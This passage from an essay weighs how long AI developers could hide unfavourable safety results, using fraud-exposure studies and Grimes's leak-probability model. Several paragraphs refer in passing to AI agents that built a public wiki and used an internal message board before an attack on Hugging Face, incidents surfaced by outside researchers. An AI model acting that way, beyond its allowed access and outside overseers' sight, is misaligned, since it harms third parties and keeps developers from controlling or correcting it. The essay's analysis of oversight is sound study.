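This figure probably overstates how often suppressed risk research is detected. An outside auditor examines every listed company's accounts each year, and a sudden fall in a company's share price attracts lawyers, but no outsider routinely checks whether companies have published their safety tests. The estimate is still a useful warning, because most misconduct seems to go unnoticed even where the law requires annual audits.

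The searches for other sites after September 4 resembled the scrutiny of Andersen's clients, but they had no comparison group. Someone would have to search equally hard for other developers' agents to learn whether OpenAI's behaved worse or only attracted more attention.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In an earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They read about 800 news articles for each case to find the person or organisation that set off its exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the media called the whistleblower.

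The company's own management or board revealed 64 of the frauds, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. No single group revealed most of the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
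| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |

Financial analysts exposed most of the rest. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds that led to larger penalties, the journalists' share rose to almost a quarter. The researchers suggested that a scoop about a large company does more for a reporter's career. That incentive should make secrets harder to keep at OpenAI or Anthropic, which reporters follow closely, than at a small industrial firm.

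Money motivated employees to report fraud. Anyone who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and such rewards are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. An AI safety researcher who reports a dangerous model usually faces the same risks without the prospect of a reward, unless the report also concerns securities fraud.

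Plaintiffs' lawyers exposed only 3% of these frauds, but lawsuits ended four of the nine concealments in the first table. This difference makes sense because securities lawyers usually sue after the bad news is out and the share price has fallen, whereas injured customers can sue first and learn what the company knew through discovery. AI harms with no identifiable victim would rarely lead to such a lawsuit.

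### How fast a secret leaks

The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that conspiracy theories such as a faked moon landing need implausibly many people to stay silent. The model covers leaks by insiders, deliberate or accidental, and leaves out discovery by outsiders. If N people know the secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, the chance L of exposure within t years is

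L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year, as in the earlier calculation for AI staff. Grimes estimated p from three real secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out.

| Secret | People he assumed knew | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
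|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Flawed forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest rate, if 5,000 people share a secret, φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^5,000, or about 0.0202. The chance of a leak within a year is then 1 − e^(−0.0202), or 2.0%. If only 50 people know, the chance is about 0.02%. The results are very different at the highest rate.

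| People who know | One year, lowest rate | One year, highest rate | Ten years, lowest rate | Ten years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 51% | 18% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 11% |

In the earlier example of a company with a harmful product, hiding a bad result paid only if the chance of a leak was below about 8%. The chance would reach that level after 20 years if 1,000 people knew the secret and leaked at Grimes's lowest rate, or after ten years if 34 people knew it and leaked at his highest.

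The original formula contained an error for groups that shrink. It multiplied the current leak rate by the whole time elapsed, so as people died, the chance that the secret had already come out appeared to fall. For 5,000 people with an average age of 40, it peaked at 38% after 29 years and then declined, which is impossible, since a secret that has leaked can't become secret again. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced tφ with the sum of φ over time:

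L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt)

The corrected chance can only rise. When the number of people stays constant, both formulas give the same result, so the correction does not affect the figures above.

A smaller problem remains in the corrected version, and in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses it. The model uses φ, a probability, as a rate of leaks. A rate can exceed 1 but a probability cannot, so the model's chance of exposure within one year can never be higher than 63%, even if a billion people know. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) has no such ceiling. For 5,000 people over one year, both formulas give 2.0% at the lowest leak rate, but at the highest rate the simpler one gives 71% instead of 51%. The flaw makes little difference for small groups or low rates.

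### Why these rates may not fit AI staff

The estimates of p depend heavily on guesses about how many people knew. Grimes used the National Security Agency's entire staff of 30,000, although far fewer people must have known about the surveillance programme. If the true number was 1,000, the rate would be about 30 times as high. For the FBI, he used 500 forensic staff. Only 28 people did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal, and counting them alone would raise the rate to 0.44% per person per year. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to favour the conspirators, so his lowest rate is close to a minimum for these three secrets.

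Grimes's leak rate could be too high for secrets in general, because all three secrets he used came out. He acknowledged this possible bias but thought his cautious choices outweighed it. Nobody can check, because that would require data on secrets that never leaked.

The people in his cases also worked for the US government, and one of the secrets was classified. An intelligence contractor who leaks can go to prison, whereas AI staff mainly risk their jobs and shares. This suggests that AI staff would leak at a higher rate, although few government employees stand to lose millions of dollars if their employer's reputation suffers.

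Staff turnover increases N, the number of people who know a secret, because people who leave a company still know it. If 50 people at a developer know of a bad result, a third of them leave within two years, and the company tells their replacements, about 67 people would then know, and 17 of them would no longer depend on the company for a salary.

The wiki incident can't provide a better rate. Nobody has published how many people at OpenAI knew, and outside researchers discovered it, which the model doesn't cover. Even if an insider had leaked it and the number of people who knew were certain, a single exposure after eleven weeks would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 17 for the yearly rate of exposure. An estimate based on the wiki would also ignore any similar incident that is still hidden.

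### How AI developers compare with the older companies

More people usually know about a bad result at an AI developer than knew about the cancers in Gardner's mice, which the sponsors tried to confine to a set of numbered copies. But some secrets at AI developers need to be kept for much less time. A cigarette company had to hide what it knew about nicotine for as long as it sold cigarettes, while a flaw in an AI model may stop mattering commercially when the next model replaces it. At Grimes's highest rate, a secret known to 50 people has about a 31% chance of leaking within 30 years but only a 1.2% chance within one year. A developer could therefore hide a flaw for most of a model's commercial life with little risk of a leak, even if it couldn't hide the flaw for decades.

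Outsiders can test a released AI model in days, whereas asbestos took more than a year to cause tumours in mice and decades to cause cancer in people. Flaws in released models are therefore much harder to conceal. GM's switch was an intermediate case, since anyone could buy the car, but nobody outside GM compared the old and new switches until there was a lawsuit.

Outside testing reveals little about models that only the developer's staff can use. The wiki became known because the agents could reach the public internet. The message board that preceded the Hugging Face attack was inside OpenAI's systems, and outsiders learned about it only because the company disclosed it and gave METR access. Anthropic's decision to suspend live internet access for its internal evaluations is a sensible safety measure, but it means misbehaving agents will leave fewer traces that volunteers can find.

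Outsiders need a developer's permission to examine its internal models. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR have access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and want to stay on good terms with the company. He called for dozens of investigators who have no relationship with OpenAI to protect. The researchers who found the wiki didn't need permission, which may be why they could publish without negotiating the wording.

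DuPont and the cigarette companies gained enormously from silence, because evidence of harm threatened the products themselves. OpenAI seems to have had little to gain by hiding the wiki, beyond avoiding another embarrassment while it dealt with Hugging Face. Disclosing the incident would not have forced it to withdraw a product.

The gain would be much larger if a finding threatened a product itself, for example by showing that a popular chatbot worsens some users' depression. Outside researchers would also take longer to test for such a harm, because they would need to follow users over time and only the company has the users' conversations. The harm would matter for longer too, since the next model might have the same effect. In these respects, such a finding would be more like Meta's research on teenagers than like the wiki.
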